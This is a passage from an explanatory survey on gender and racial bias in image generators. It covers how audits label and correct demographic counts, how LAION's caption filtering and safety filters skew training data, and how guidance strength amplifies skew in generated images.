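The researchers also measured whether a model makes members of one group look alike. Software converted each face into a list of numbers, and they compared the average similarity within a group with the average similarity between groups. In Imagen's output, the darkest faces had an average similarity of 0.405, compared with 0.183 for faces of medium lightness. But only 40 images fell into the darkest category, and face-recognition software may be worse at telling darker faces apart.

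### Skin tone

Racial labels can miss large differences in skin tone between models, even when the models depict the same share of Black people. Among the faces labelled Black in the proxy audit, average lightness was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion, 48.0 for FLUX Schnell and 50.1 for Imagen, on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white).

The Fitzpatrick scale, which many audits use, classifies how skin reacts to ultraviolet light and distinguishes light tones more finely than dark ones. The Monk scale was a response to that weakness. A person or program compares the skin in an image with its ten reference shades and picks the nearest. Mucher and colleagues found neighbouring shades hard to separate by sampling colours, so they used continuous measurements. Their software located the skin in each image, averaged its colour and converted the result to CIELAB, a colour system with separate values for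 lightness, red-green and yellow-blue.

Both approaches have trouble with lighting, because the colour of a pixel depends on the light as well as the skin. Photographers correct for this with an object of known colour. If a grey wall looks orange, software can shift all the colours until the wall is grey, and then measure the face. In a generated picture, nobody knows what colour the wall was supposed to be, so the correction is a guess. The correction also doesn't remove shadows on the face, but a program can reduce their effect by discarding the darkest and brightest patches of skin.

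Another option is to keep the lighting similar from the start. Mucher and colleagues asked for ID-style photos with a clean background, though they still list lighting and shadows as possible sources of error. Publishing both corrected and uncorrected values would be sensible, since a correction would hide the bias of a model that habitually puts dark-skinned people in dim light.

### Biases that nobody listed in advance

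Counting the women and men in generated images cannot detect other patterns, such as every nurse wearing a mask, so several methods use a language model to suggest which attributes to check.

OpenBias, which D'Incà and colleagues published in 2024, starts from a collection of real captions. A language model uses them to propose attributes that might be skewed, along with questions such as "What is the person's age?" The image generator then makes images from the captions, and a visual question-answering model answers the questions. OpenBias can miss biases that the captions don't suggest, as Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025) point out in *MINETHEGAP*.

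*TIBET* (2023) starts from a single prompt. GPT-3 suggests ways the output might be biased, such as physical appearance or ableism, and writes alternative prompts for each. The generator produces images for the original and every alternative, and a Concept Association Score measures how similar the sets are. If the images for "a doctor" are much closer to those for "a male doctor" than to those for "a female doctor", the model depicts doctors as male by default. The comparison uses answers to questions about each image as well as CLIP. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) explains that bias usually lies in particular details, whereas CLIP's numbers summarise the whole picture.

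Cohen and colleagues' method also searches for the prompts to test. A language model writes a first batch, and the program scores each prompt for bias and keeps those with the highest scores. The language model then writes variations on these and adds some new random prompts, and the cycle repeats.

To score a prompt, the language model writes several plausible interpretations of it, and CLIP measures how similar each one is to each image. The program finds the highest similarity for each interpretation and for each image. It then averages the lowest of the interpretations' values with the lowest of the images' values, and divides by the mean of all the similarities. A lower score means more bias. For example, the interpretations of "a nurse" might be "a male nurse" and "a female nurse", with a similarity of 0.30 for a good match and 0.20 for a poor one. If the two images show a man and a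 woman, every interpretation and image has a good match, and the score is 0.30 ÷ 0.25 = 1.2. If both show women, "a male nurse" has only poor matches, and the score drops to 0.25 ÷ 0.25 = 1.0.

Cohen and colleagues tested the score on portraits of professions from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The score's ranking of the professions correlated at 0.72 with a ranking based on US workforce data, slightly better than the 0.68 that Luccioni's team had achieved. When they replaced CLIP with each of two other encoders, the correlation fell to 0.63 and 0.62. This evidence is useful but somewhat indirect, because it shows that the score tracks how segregated each job is in reality, which may differ from how skewed the model's pictures are.

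All of these methods still use a reference distribution, but they let a language model choose it, and that model may have blind spots of its own. Little independent evidence shows how much these methods miss. *AutoDebias* (2025) reports that its own method identified the bias correctly in 91.6% of cases, compared with 31.1% for OpenBias. But the test came from the developers of the rival method and included features such as spiky hair and sleeve tattoos, which OpenBias was not designed to detect.

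### Association tests

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure how quickly people pair ideas such as "career" and "men". Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) adapted the test to image generators in *T2IAT*. To test whether a model links science with boys, they generated images of "a child studying astronomy", then replaced "child" with male and female words and generated more. The association of each "child" image is its average similarity to the male images minus its average similarity to the female ones, as measured by CLIP. The test score is the average association for science prompts minus the average for arts prompts.

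To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the science and arts images 1,000 times and counted how often a random division produced a larger difference. They also divided the score by the spread of the individual associations to get an effect size, for which 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.

Four of the eight tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1 gave statistically significant results. The model associated careers with men and family with women, with an effect size of 0.64. It associated straight people with pleasant images more strongly than it did gay people, with an effect size of 1.11. It associated dark skin with pleasant images more strongly than light skin, the reverse of the usual human bias, with an effect size of −1.24. The science and arts test showed no significant difference.

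That last result does not show that the model drew boys and girls equally. Wang and colleagues note that nearly all their sample images for science showed boys. If the images for arts also showed mostly boys, the two associations would cancel out. An association test is useful for ideas that are hard to count, such as pleasantness, but a simple count is more informative for gender.

### How accurate are the labels?

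Vandewiele and colleagues labelled all 15,000 of their images themselves and found it easy to choose between male and female in nearly every case. Most larger audits use software to label the images. Software trained on real photographs may be less accurate on synthetic ones. Researchers can test this by generating faces from prompts that name a gender and race, then checking whether the software's labels match the prompts.

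The accuracy of automated gender and race labels depends on the program that classifies the faces. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), FairFace and CLIP identified gender correctly in more than 99% of faces and race in about 95%. DeepFace was correct in 93% of faces for gender and 88% for race. Accuracy may be lower in an ordinary audit, because a prompt for "three Black women" probably produces faces that are easier to classify than a prompt for "a person" does.

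Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, found much larger errors when they separated women from men. On faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DeepFace classified every man as male but only 76.5% of women as female, and only 58.5% of Black women. When the prompt included the word "unhappy", the figure for women was 9.7%. FairFace labelled 99.8% of the neutral women correctly, which suggests that the errors came from DeepFace and not from the images. At the 76.5% rate, a generator that drew equal numbers of women and men would appear to draw 62% men.

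Labels can also be too coarse. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) puts white, Middle Eastern and Latino people in one category, and East Asian and Southeast Asian people in another. A model could stop depicting Latino people without changing its score, as long as it replaced them with white people. When Doh and colleagues asked two versions of Stable Diffusion for Asian people, they saw only East Asian features, which a single "Asian" label would also hide.

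Nearly all audits also label each face as either "man" or "woman". They therefore cannot measure how a model depicts non-binary people, and they don't record when a face is ambiguous. Adding more labels would partly help, but the labels would still record only perceived gender.

Some newer audits use general vision-language models as labellers because they can answer almost any question about an image. For the proxy audit, Mucher and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label race, and two team members checked 300 images. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa was 0.786 between the two people and averaged 0.715 between them and Gemini, so much of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of judging race from an image. Agreement on who looked Hispanic was only 0.463. Gemini often labelled faces as Hispanic when the people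 considered them white, so the audit's Hispanic figures are unreliable and it may understate how many white people the models generated.

Labelling errors don't invalidate every finding. Wei and colleagues argue that if a model's output matched the reference, labelling errors would have to be as large as the reported skew to explain it. A program that mislabels 4% of faces cannot make an even split look like 95% men, but it could easily account for a difference of two or three points between models. The same team found that its attractiveness ratings were wrong for 23% of women but 9% of men, so an overall accuracy figure is not enough to judge whether labelling errors explain a skew.

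### Correcting the count

Suppose a model draws 50 women and 950 men in 1,000 images, and a program mislabels the gender of 4% of each group. It labels 48 of the women correctly but also labels 38 of the men as women. The audit therefore counts 86 images as women, though nearly half of them show men, and reports a share of 8.6% instead of the true 5%.

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, express this as a formula. If p is the true share of women, a the proportion of women labelled correctly and b the proportion of men labelled correctly, then:

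reported share = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Rearranging it gives the correction:

p = (reported share − (1 − b)) ÷ (a + b − 1)

In the example, that is (0.086 − 0.04) ÷ 0.92 = 0.05. Applying the same correction to both ends of the interval makes it wider. With more than two groups, the auditor needs a table showing how often the program confuses each group with each of the others.

Teo and colleagues tested the correction method on hand-labelled images. Women made up 18.6% of Stable Diffusion's faces for "an individual". The estimate using CLIP was 20.3%, which the correction lowered to 18.7%. For StyleGAN2, an older type of face generator, the true share was 64.2%. The estimate using a program with 86% accuracy was 53.2%, which the correction raised to 63.6%. Teo and colleagues also point out that some published methods for reducing bias claimed improvements smaller than the measurement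 errors found in their study.

The correction depends on accurate error rates. Teo and colleagues took theirs from real photographs and found them close enough for their generated images. This won't always hold, because Doh and colleagues found that DeepFace's accuracy varied with the model, the race and the mood in the prompt. It is safer to estimate the error rates by hand-labelling a sample of the images under test. DeepFace also recognised fewer than 10% of women with unhappy faces, and at rates that low, a + b − 1 is so close to zero that the correction magnifies any small error more than tenfold.

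Classifier errors could affect results like those of Gupta and Brown, who used DeepFace to label gender and checked 50 images by hand. Only two labels were wrong, which is reassuring, but the 50 images came from several models, so the error rate for any one model could be higher. On images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Doh and colleagues found that DeepFace recognised 51.1% of women and 99.6% of men. Correcting for those rates would raise the share of women that Gupta and Brown reported for that model from 22.7% to 44%. The corrected figure is probably too high, because Doh and colleagues used closely cropped faces, a third of them Black, and DeepFace did worst on Black women. Still, DeepFace recognised women better in images from newer models, so part of the rise in women that Gupta and Brown saw in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium could come from the labelling.

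### Wording, settings and access

Small changes to a prompt can affect the results more than all these errors. Vandewiele and colleagues put "beautiful", "aesthetic", "corporate", "neutral" or nothing before the word "portrait" and generated 100 images for each combination of model, wording and hospital job. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 79% of paramedics were men with no added word, and 21% were men with "beautiful". They report 94% for "corporate", a difference of 73 points from "beautiful". However, their published counts for "corporate", 94 men and 16 women, add up to 110. If the 16 is right, 84% were men and the difference was 63 points. In FLUX.1-dev, 5% of surgeons were men with "beautiful" and 67% were men with "corporate".

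Rewording the prompt hardly changed other results. Qwen-Image's results changed noticeably only for paramedics, and every model drew only women as nurses, whatever the wording. A model whose results vary little across phrasings can therefore still be unbalanced.

"Beautiful" has obvious associations with women, but even phrases that mean nearly the same thing can produce different proportions of women. In Teo and colleagues' hand-labelled Stable Diffusion images, women made up 22.6% of faces for "one person" and 54.8% for "a person". Balestri found similar differences between neutral phrases in two commercial models. Generating more images from one phrasing makes the estimate for that phrasing more precise, but doesn't show how much the result depends on the wording.

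Bias scores also depend on generation settings. Cohen and colleagues ran 45 prompts through three versions of Stable Diffusion at different levels of guidance, keeping the starting noise the same, and their bias score worsened as guidance increased. Two teams can therefore get different results from the same model if they use different guidance levels.

With open models, researchers can at least record these settings and repeat the test, which is harder with commercial products. Vandewiele and colleagues left out models such as DALL·E 3 because web interfaces and developer APIs can add hidden instructions to the prompt and may change without notice. An API test can show what a business customer would get from that API on that date. The consumer app may rewrite or filter requests differently, so measuring what its users see requires a separate test in the app, using fresh conversations and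 recording the date, the product version, and the number of requests that returned no image.

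## How do web images and captions carry stereotypes?

An image generator learns what a doctor looks like from the captioned pictures its developers collected. Many companies keep these collections private, so researchers have mostly studied public ones, especially those of LAION, a non-profit research group. The best known is LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to images with their captions. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of this list.

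### How a web page becomes training data

The LAION-5B team started with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched the pages' code for images with alternative text (alt text), a description that screen-reader software can read aloud to blind users, and used that text as each image's caption.

The dataset excluded images without alt text. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt text. Of the images that did, 10.9% had an uninformative word such as "blank". Alt text was rarer on Twitter. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) cites a study of 9.2 million tweets in which only 0.1% had it. The method therefore captures online shops better than the pictures people post of themselves. Site owners also write alt text to attract search engines,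 so a caption may name a product and leave out the person wearing it.

The LAION team then downloaded the images and removed very short captions, very small files and redundant images. Finally, they used CLIP to score how well each caption matched its image, and discarded English pairs below 0.28 and pairs in other languages below 0.26. Just under 6 billion of about 50 billion pairs remained. For *LAION-400M*, an earlier dataset of 400 million pairs, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) had used a stricter cut-off of 0.3, which they chose by inspecting examples.

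### Whom the CLIP score removes

Filtering by this score removes many captions unrelated to their images. But CLIP learned which words fit which pictures from the web, so it also learned the web's stereotypes. When Radford and colleagues tested it on photographs of members of the US Congress, CLIP attached labels such as "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. Suppose two photographs both have the accurate caption "a doctor at work", but the one of a man scores 0.29 and the one of a woman scores 0.27. LAION's cut-off for English would discard only the photograph of the woman.

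Hong and colleagues tested what such a filter removes. They took 12.8 million pairs from DataComp, a public benchmark for building datasets, and kept the 30% with the highest CLIP scores. In about 11,000 images with a single face, men's share rose from about 59% before filtering to 62% after it, which means they outnumbered women by 42.1% before and 63.9% after. Older women passed the filter less often than older men, and boys less often than girls. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" failed more often than captions with other identity terms.

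Race did not follow the same pattern. The filter removed faces labelled Asian at the highest rate, then white, then Latino, and faces labelled Black at the lowest. The study can't show that a person's identity caused a pair to fail, because pictures of some groups may come from websites with better alt text. Pairs from stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate, 20 percentage points above the next type of website. The filter therefore shifts the data towards staged pictures, such as those in which a photographer has chosen a model to look like a doctor.

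### Who appears in the data

Three audits have counted the people in web datasets. Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (*Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, 2023) paid crowd workers to label people in Google Conceptual Captions, an early web dataset of 3.3 million image-caption pairs. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, 2025) used software to label nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (*Unmasking LAION-5B*, 2026) ran two classifiers on faces from the 2024 version of LAION-5B. LAION withdrew the original version in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse images in it.

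| Audit | People labelled | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues, Google Conceptual Captions | 35,347 | 63.6% | 62.5% |
| Girrbach and colleagues, LAION-400M | 199.9 million | 42% (women 35%) | 28% (over half unclear) |
| Dominguez-Catena and colleagues, LAION-5B | 79,902 | 57–61% or over 70%, depending on the classifier | 50–60% |

The figures for LAION-400M look lower because the software could label people "unclear". Among people with a clear label, about 55% were men and well over half were white. For LAION-5B, the estimate of 57–61% men comes from FairFace and the higher one from DeepFace. DeepFace often mistakes women for men in generated images, so FairFace's estimate is more credible. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues could retrieve only 46% of the images they sampled because many links no longer worked. Their margin of error, about half a percentage point,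 doesn't account for any difference between the images they retrieved and the rest.

Garcia and colleagues conclude that their web data is more unbalanced than COCO, a dataset with handwritten captions. Men's share exceeded women's by 28.5 points in the web data and 23.7 points in COCO. But about 29% of the people in COCO had no gender label, which makes its gap look smaller. Excluding them, men made up 67% of the people in COCO and 64% in the web data. Captioning by hand evidently doesn't balance a dataset if the photographs themselves are unbalanced.

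### What the people are doing

Even a dataset with equal numbers of women and men could show them in different roles. In Google Conceptual Captions, 42.8% of the women were posing and 5.1% were doing sport, compared with 21% and 26.9% of the men.

In LAION-5B, women were overrepresented among younger adults and men among older ones. Men were also overrepresented among angry faces (0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association) and women among happy ones (0.19). The software that labelled the expressions was right only about two-thirds of the time on its own test images, and it may label the same expression differently on a man and a woman. Still, the result fits Wei and colleagues' finding that the word "angry" produced more men and more middle-aged people in generated portraits.

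Girrbach and colleagues searched LAION-400M for captions containing any of 63 words related to crime. In the matching images, men's share was 57% higher than in the whole dataset, Black people's was 51% higher, and Middle Eastern people's was 206% higher, or about triple. White and East Asian people's shares were each 22% lower. The person pictured may be a police officer, a lawyer or a victim rather than a suspect, but a model that learns from these pairs may still associate the face with the crime-related word.

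Some groups appear disproportionately in sexual material. In their 2021 audit of LAION-400M, Birhane and colleagues found 34,516 captions containing "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin. In 34.1% of these cases, the caption or link included a term such as "porn", "sex" or "rape". The figure was 28.2% for "Latina" and 16.4% for "nun". These percentages are probably too high, because the list of terms also included "hot" and "adult". If the search matched parts of words, it would also have counted "photo", which contains "hot". But the problem is real, since typing "Latina" or just "Asian" into the dataset's search tool also brought up pornographic images.

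### What the caption leaves out

Writers tend to name a person's gender or race when it seems unusual. An editor might caption a photograph of a woman "female doctor with patient" but would usually caption one of a man "doctor with patient". Linguists call this pattern, in which the default category goes unlabeled, markedness. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) explains how researchers extended the idea from grammar to social categories such as whiteness and masculinity, which often go unnamed.

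Suppose a dataset contains 100 captioned photographs of doctors, 70 of men and 30 of women. None of the men's captions mention gender, but 20 of the women's do. Of the 80 captions that just say "doctor", 70 describe men. The word on its own, as a user would type it in "a photo of a doctor", therefore goes with a man 88% of the time, although men are only 70% of the doctors. The pattern reverses for nurses, because people tend to specify gender when the nurse is a man, as in "male nurse".

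Direct evidence from captions is fairly weak. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (2019) reports that annotators wrote "people" more often for groups of men than for groups of women, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

CLIP provides better evidence, since it learned from web captions. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compared how well white faces matched "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a white person". The phrase without a race was the better match for 51%, 54% and 33% of white faces in three sets of images. For Black and Asian faces, CLIP scored the phrase that named the race higher. Whiteness is therefore CLIP's default only relative to other groups, since most white faces in the third set were a better match for "a photo of a white person".

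Wolfe and Caliskan, whose 2022 work Balestri summarises, found the same asymmetry for gender as well as race. They also found that CLIP associated being American with being white, and that generators guided by CLIP could lighten the skin in a picture of a Black person when the prompt named a national identity.

### Captions from a machine

Many developers no longer rely on alt text. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes it as standard practice to have a vision-language model write a new, detailed caption for each training image. Recaptioning could weaken markedness, because the caption no longer depends on what a web editor found remarkable, but it doesn't change who is in the pictures.

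The captioning model also adds its own biases. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (2024) found that more detailed machine captions worsened gender bias on COCO images. Developers could check captions for this bias before training, but current checks may not be designed to find it. Oh and colleagues' audit covers eight kinds of claim, including objects, counts and lighting, but has no separate category for gender or race.

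### Languages and countries

LAION-5B includes 2.32 billion image-text pairs in English, 2.26 billion in more than 100 other languages, and 1.27 billion whose language the software could not identify. Russian is the most common of the other languages, at 10.6% of the multilingual part, followed by French, German, Spanish and Chinese. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found that the multilingual part was more male than the English part. It was also only slightly more racially diverse, perhaps because four of these five languages are European.

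Filtering can narrow the coverage further. In Hong and colleagues' test, 35.5% of captions were in English before filtering, and 48% of those passed, compared with 30% of all pairs. English would therefore make up about 57% of what remained. Captions in Spanish, Dutch and French passed more often than those in most non-Western languages, and images from non-Western web domains passed less often. The loss in LAION-5B may have been smaller, because its builders scored other languages with a multilingual version of CLIP and used a lower cut-off.

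### Does more data help?

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested some dataset builders' argument that bad captions matter less in a large enough collection. In *Into the LAION's Den*, they ran hate-speech software on captions from LAION-400M and from the English part of LAION-5B, which is more than five times as large. The software flagged 0.298% of captions in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger one, a relative increase of about 15%, or five extra captions in every 10,000. The larger dataset also had a looser CLIP cut-off, which the researchers suggest as one possible cause, so the increase may not be due to size. Size is also a poor guide to variety, because nearly 30% of the English part consists of duplicates. A widely copied stock photograph of a male doctor, for example, can count many times.

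Training on more image-caption pairs has mixed effects on stereotyping. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), by Birhane, Dehdashtian and Prabhu, tested 14 vision-language models trained on either 400 million or 2 billion pairs. In the larger models, more data raised the probability of classifying a Black man as a criminal by 65% and a Latino man by 69%. In the smaller models, it lowered these probabilities by 20% and 47%. An earlier version of the test, in *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), had found that the average "criminal" score for Black men rose from 0.22 to 0.65, but the later results show that this increase doesn't hold for every model.

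### How much of a model's bias the data predicts

Girrbach and colleagues measured how closely a model's gender bias follows its training data, using more than 2,000 concepts such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each concept, they found the captions in LAION-400M that contained the word, kept the images that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share with women. They then generated up to 100 usable images per concept with each of two early versions of Stable Diffusion and calculated the share of women in those.

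A straight line fitted to the results had an R² of 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4, so the share of women among people pictured with a word in the data predicts nearly two-thirds of the variation between concepts in the model's output. For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, R² was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on the test photographs.

R² measures how closely the points follow a line, whatever its slope, so a model that doubled every moderate skew could still have an R² of 1. The 64% figure therefore doesn't show that the data causes 64% of the bias and the model causes the rest. The remaining 36% also includes labelling errors, chance differences between sets of generated images, and the mismatch between LAION-400M and the parts of LAION-5B on which Stable Diffusion trained. The model may also learn some associations indirectly. If "engineer" often appears with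 "helmet", and helmets mostly appear on men, the model could learn to associate engineers with men even from captions that never mention the two together.

For race, the results were inconclusive, because too few concepts appeared often enough with non-white people.

### When safety filters remove women

Developers also filter training data for safety, which can introduce another skew. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how OpenAI removed violent and sexual images using classifiers that took only the image as input. OpenAI tuned the classifiers to catch as many of these images as possible, accepting many false positives. The classifiers removed about 5% of the dataset, mostly images that did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

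To see the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained one version of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, on the full data and another on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first produced more men than women, while the second produced almost only men. OpenAI suggests that the data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, so even an accurate filter would remove more images of women, and that the classifiers may also have been biased. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* repeats both explanations.

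OpenAI then counted words in the captions. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would then make up about 48% of their combined uses. A shift that small can't by itself explain the result for chief executives. The filter may have removed a much larger share of women from business pictures in particular, or the model may have enlarged the difference.

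To correct the skew, OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight in training. It trained another classifier on equal numbers of images from the two datasets and had it estimate which one each image came from. The weight of an image x was:

weight(x) = P(unfiltered | x) ÷ P(filtered | x)

If the classifier estimates an 80% chance that an image came from the unfiltered data, its weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and the model learns from it as though it appeared four times. Images that resemble the removed ones therefore count for more. OpenAI used a simple classifier so that it would pick up broad categories of image rather than the filter's exact rule.

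With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within 1% of their original values. The GLIDE model also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples OpenAI had found. But the unfiltered model already favoured male chief executives, and reweighting only restored that skew. It also gives the remaining pictures of women more weight in training, but can't restore the variety lost with the removed ones.

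### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI published these percentages and said the dataset held hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, but nobody outside the company can repeat the count. CLIP's training data is also unavailable, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). This also affects open models because early versions of Stable Diffusion used OpenAI's CLIP as their text encoder. In their study of hate speech in LAION, Birhane and colleagues criticise Google's papers on its Imagen and Parti generators for omitting critical details about the training data.

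Without access to the training data, an auditor can't count the people in it, see whom the filters removed, or read the captions. The auditor also can't tell whether a skew, such as the surplus of women in Gemini's images, came from the original photographs, from reweighting, or from a later correction.

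## Does the model copy the skew in its data or enlarge it?

Girrbach and colleagues showed that Stable Diffusion generates more women for words that are paired with more women in LAION, but the model could still enlarge the skew. To check, researchers take an occupation and compare the share of women in the model's training images with the share in the images it generates.

Some researchers measure amplification against workforce statistics instead, as Gupta and Brown do with US figures. The result may then depend on the country. Earlier work found models more skewed than US labour statistics, but *BAFIS* found no amplification relative to German statistics.

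*Fair Diffusion* (2023) made an early comparison of Stable Diffusion's output with its training data, LAION-5B. The output was more skewed than the data for some occupations, about equally skewed for coaches, and less skewed for designers.

### The amplification paradox

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, made the comparison for 62 occupations. They wanted to know why a model trained to fit its data would exaggerate that data's bias. They used four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" and "A photo of an engineer at work", and generated 500 images per prompt for each occupation. For the training side, they sampled 500 image-caption pairs whose caption named the occupation. They kept only images with a single face whose gender CLIP could label with at least 90% confidence. Their measure was:

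amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Amplification is how much further the percentage of women is from 50% in the generated images than in the training images. Women made up 25% of engineers in the training images and 10% in the generated ones. Those figures are 25 and 40 points from 50%, so amplification was 15 points. The average for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 12.57 points, excluding occupations that leaned towards one gender in the training data and the other in the output.

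But an average of 59.5% of the captions stated a gender, while none of the prompts did. Captions also stated gender more often when it was unusual for the job. For female mechanics, 68% of captions did so, compared with 30% for male mechanics. This is clearer evidence of markedness than the COCO captions provided. Among engineers, women made up 40% of those whose captions stated a gender and 10% of those whose captions did not. The model's 10% therefore matched the photographs whose captions, like the prompt, stated no gender.

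Captions differed from prompts in other ways. A "president" in a caption was often the head of a company or an association, whereas the model drew national leaders. To find a closer match, the researchers used a language model to select the 500 captions most similar in meaning to each prompt. They then also removed captions that stated a gender.

| Training images used for comparison | Amplification, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Amplification, Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
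|---|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 points | 12.07 points |
| Captions that state no gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 | 3.59 |

About two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared, and what remained depended on the prompt's wording. Version 1.4 amplified the skew by 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of", which could be due to chance, and by 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of", which is too much to be due to chance.

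Seshadri and colleagues then removed the mismatch by using the training captions as prompts, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. Much of this agreement between the generated images and the training data is unsurprising, because most of the captions stated a gender and the model followed it 98.41% of the time. Captions that stated no gender are more informative. Amplification for these was 2.05 points, which is small but statistically distinguishable from zero.

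A user who types "engineer" still gets 10% women, but the correction changes the diagnosis. It suggests that developers should look at how captions are written as well as at how the model learns. The correction also depends on a judgement about which photographs make a fair baseline. The model amplifies the skew relative to all the engineers in its data, but copies it relative to the engineers whose captions resemble the prompt. Smith and colleagues give the 25% and 10% figures as their example of amplification, which is correct only if the baseline is all the engineers.

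### Gender in the text encoder

Seshadri and colleagues could not isolate the effect of CLIP, Stable Diffusion's text encoder, because OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data. A separate study, *Bias Begets Bias* (2024), examined the encoder directly, using cosine similarity to compare CLIP's representation of an occupation with its representations of the "male" and "female" versions. Cosine similarity is 1 when two representations point in exactly the same direction.

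| Occupation | Similarity to "male" version | Similarity to "female" version |
|---|---|---|
| firefighter | 0.971 | 0.919 |
| doctor | 0.962 | 0.947 |
| librarian | 0.962 | 0.951 |
| nurse | 0.951 | 0.973 |

"Firefighter" leans towards men and "nurse" towards women, as expected. But "librarian" also leans towards men, although most librarians are women, so these numbers are a poor guide to the gender a model will draw for any one job. This may be because the word "female" changes a phrase's representation more than "male" does.

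*Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compared neutral prompts with masculine and feminine versions in Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1. The neutral prompts were closer to the masculine ones than to the feminine ones in the text encoder, during denoising and in the finished images. Version 1.4 uses a different text encoder from the other two, so the pattern isn't specific to one encoder.

The study concludes that the bias originates in the text encoder. This slightly overstates the case, because the generator also learned from photographs. If the encoder gives "doctor" and "male doctor" distinct representations, the generator can learn a different mix of people for each, even if the representations are close together. Closeness matters more when the training data contains few examples of a caption and the generator has to generalize from similar ones. Showing that the encoder causes the skew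 would require changing the encoder while keeping the generator and its training data the same.

### How guidance enlarges a skew

Guidance gives a clearer mechanism for amplification. At each denoising step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and another with an empty prompt. The sampler multiplies the difference between them by the guidance strength and adds the result to the empty-prompt prediction. A strength of 1 gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and higher strengths exaggerate whatever distinguishes that prediction from the empty-prompt one.

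Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, give the idealised rule for the resulting images. If the prompt fits every image of a group equally well, the rule for groups is:

group's weight = prior share × (likelihood of the prompt for that group)^w

The prior share is the group's share when there is no prompt, and w is the guidance strength. Dividing a group's weight by the total of the weights gives that group's share of the images. Suppose the model draws men and women equally often without a prompt, and "engineer" is four times as likely to go with an image of a man as with an image of a woman.

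| Guidance strength | Weights, men to women | Share of men |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 98% |

Real samplers only approximate this rule. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) explains that the standard method for sampling from the idealised distribution would be too slow to be practical. Guidance is instead equivalent to alternating between a denoising step and a correction towards the idealised distribution at the current noise level, and these steps don't necessarily produce the distribution in the formula.

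Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, exactly solved a simplified case in which the images for a prompt form several clusters and the unprompted images form one broad cloud. Guidance exaggerates each cluster's features and also pulls the results towards the single image the model would produce from zero starting noise. This pull is limited, so the images become less varied but not identical. The theory concerns images in general, but it suggests that guidance need not always favour the largest demographic group.

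Kim and colleagues tested guidance on a small model whose training data they controlled completely. They coloured handwritten digits red or green, with digits standing for occupations and colours for genders, and varied the share of red from 20% to 80% across the digits. At guidance strength 1, the colour shares in the generated images were about 2 percentage points from those in the training data. The gap widened as guidance increased, and about two-thirds of that widening occurred between the two lowest settings. In this experiment, the model copied the skew in its data, and guidance caused most of the enlargement. When they guided the same model with a classifier trained on the opposite colours, the shift reversed direction.

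They then generated faces for 33 occupations with three open models. In a version of FLUX.2, they tested five guidance strengths from 1 to 5, and the highest and lowest shares of women in an occupation differed by an average of 15.9 percentage points. Some of that difference is chance, because the highest of five estimates will exceed the lowest even if guidance has no effect.

The researchers tested 25 occupations, with four phrasings of each prompt, to see whether stronger guidance increased the share of images showing the gender that holds most of those jobs in the real world. In FLUX.2, it did so in 96.2% of cases for mostly male jobs but only 39.6% for mostly female ones. In Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were 75.0% and 70.8%.

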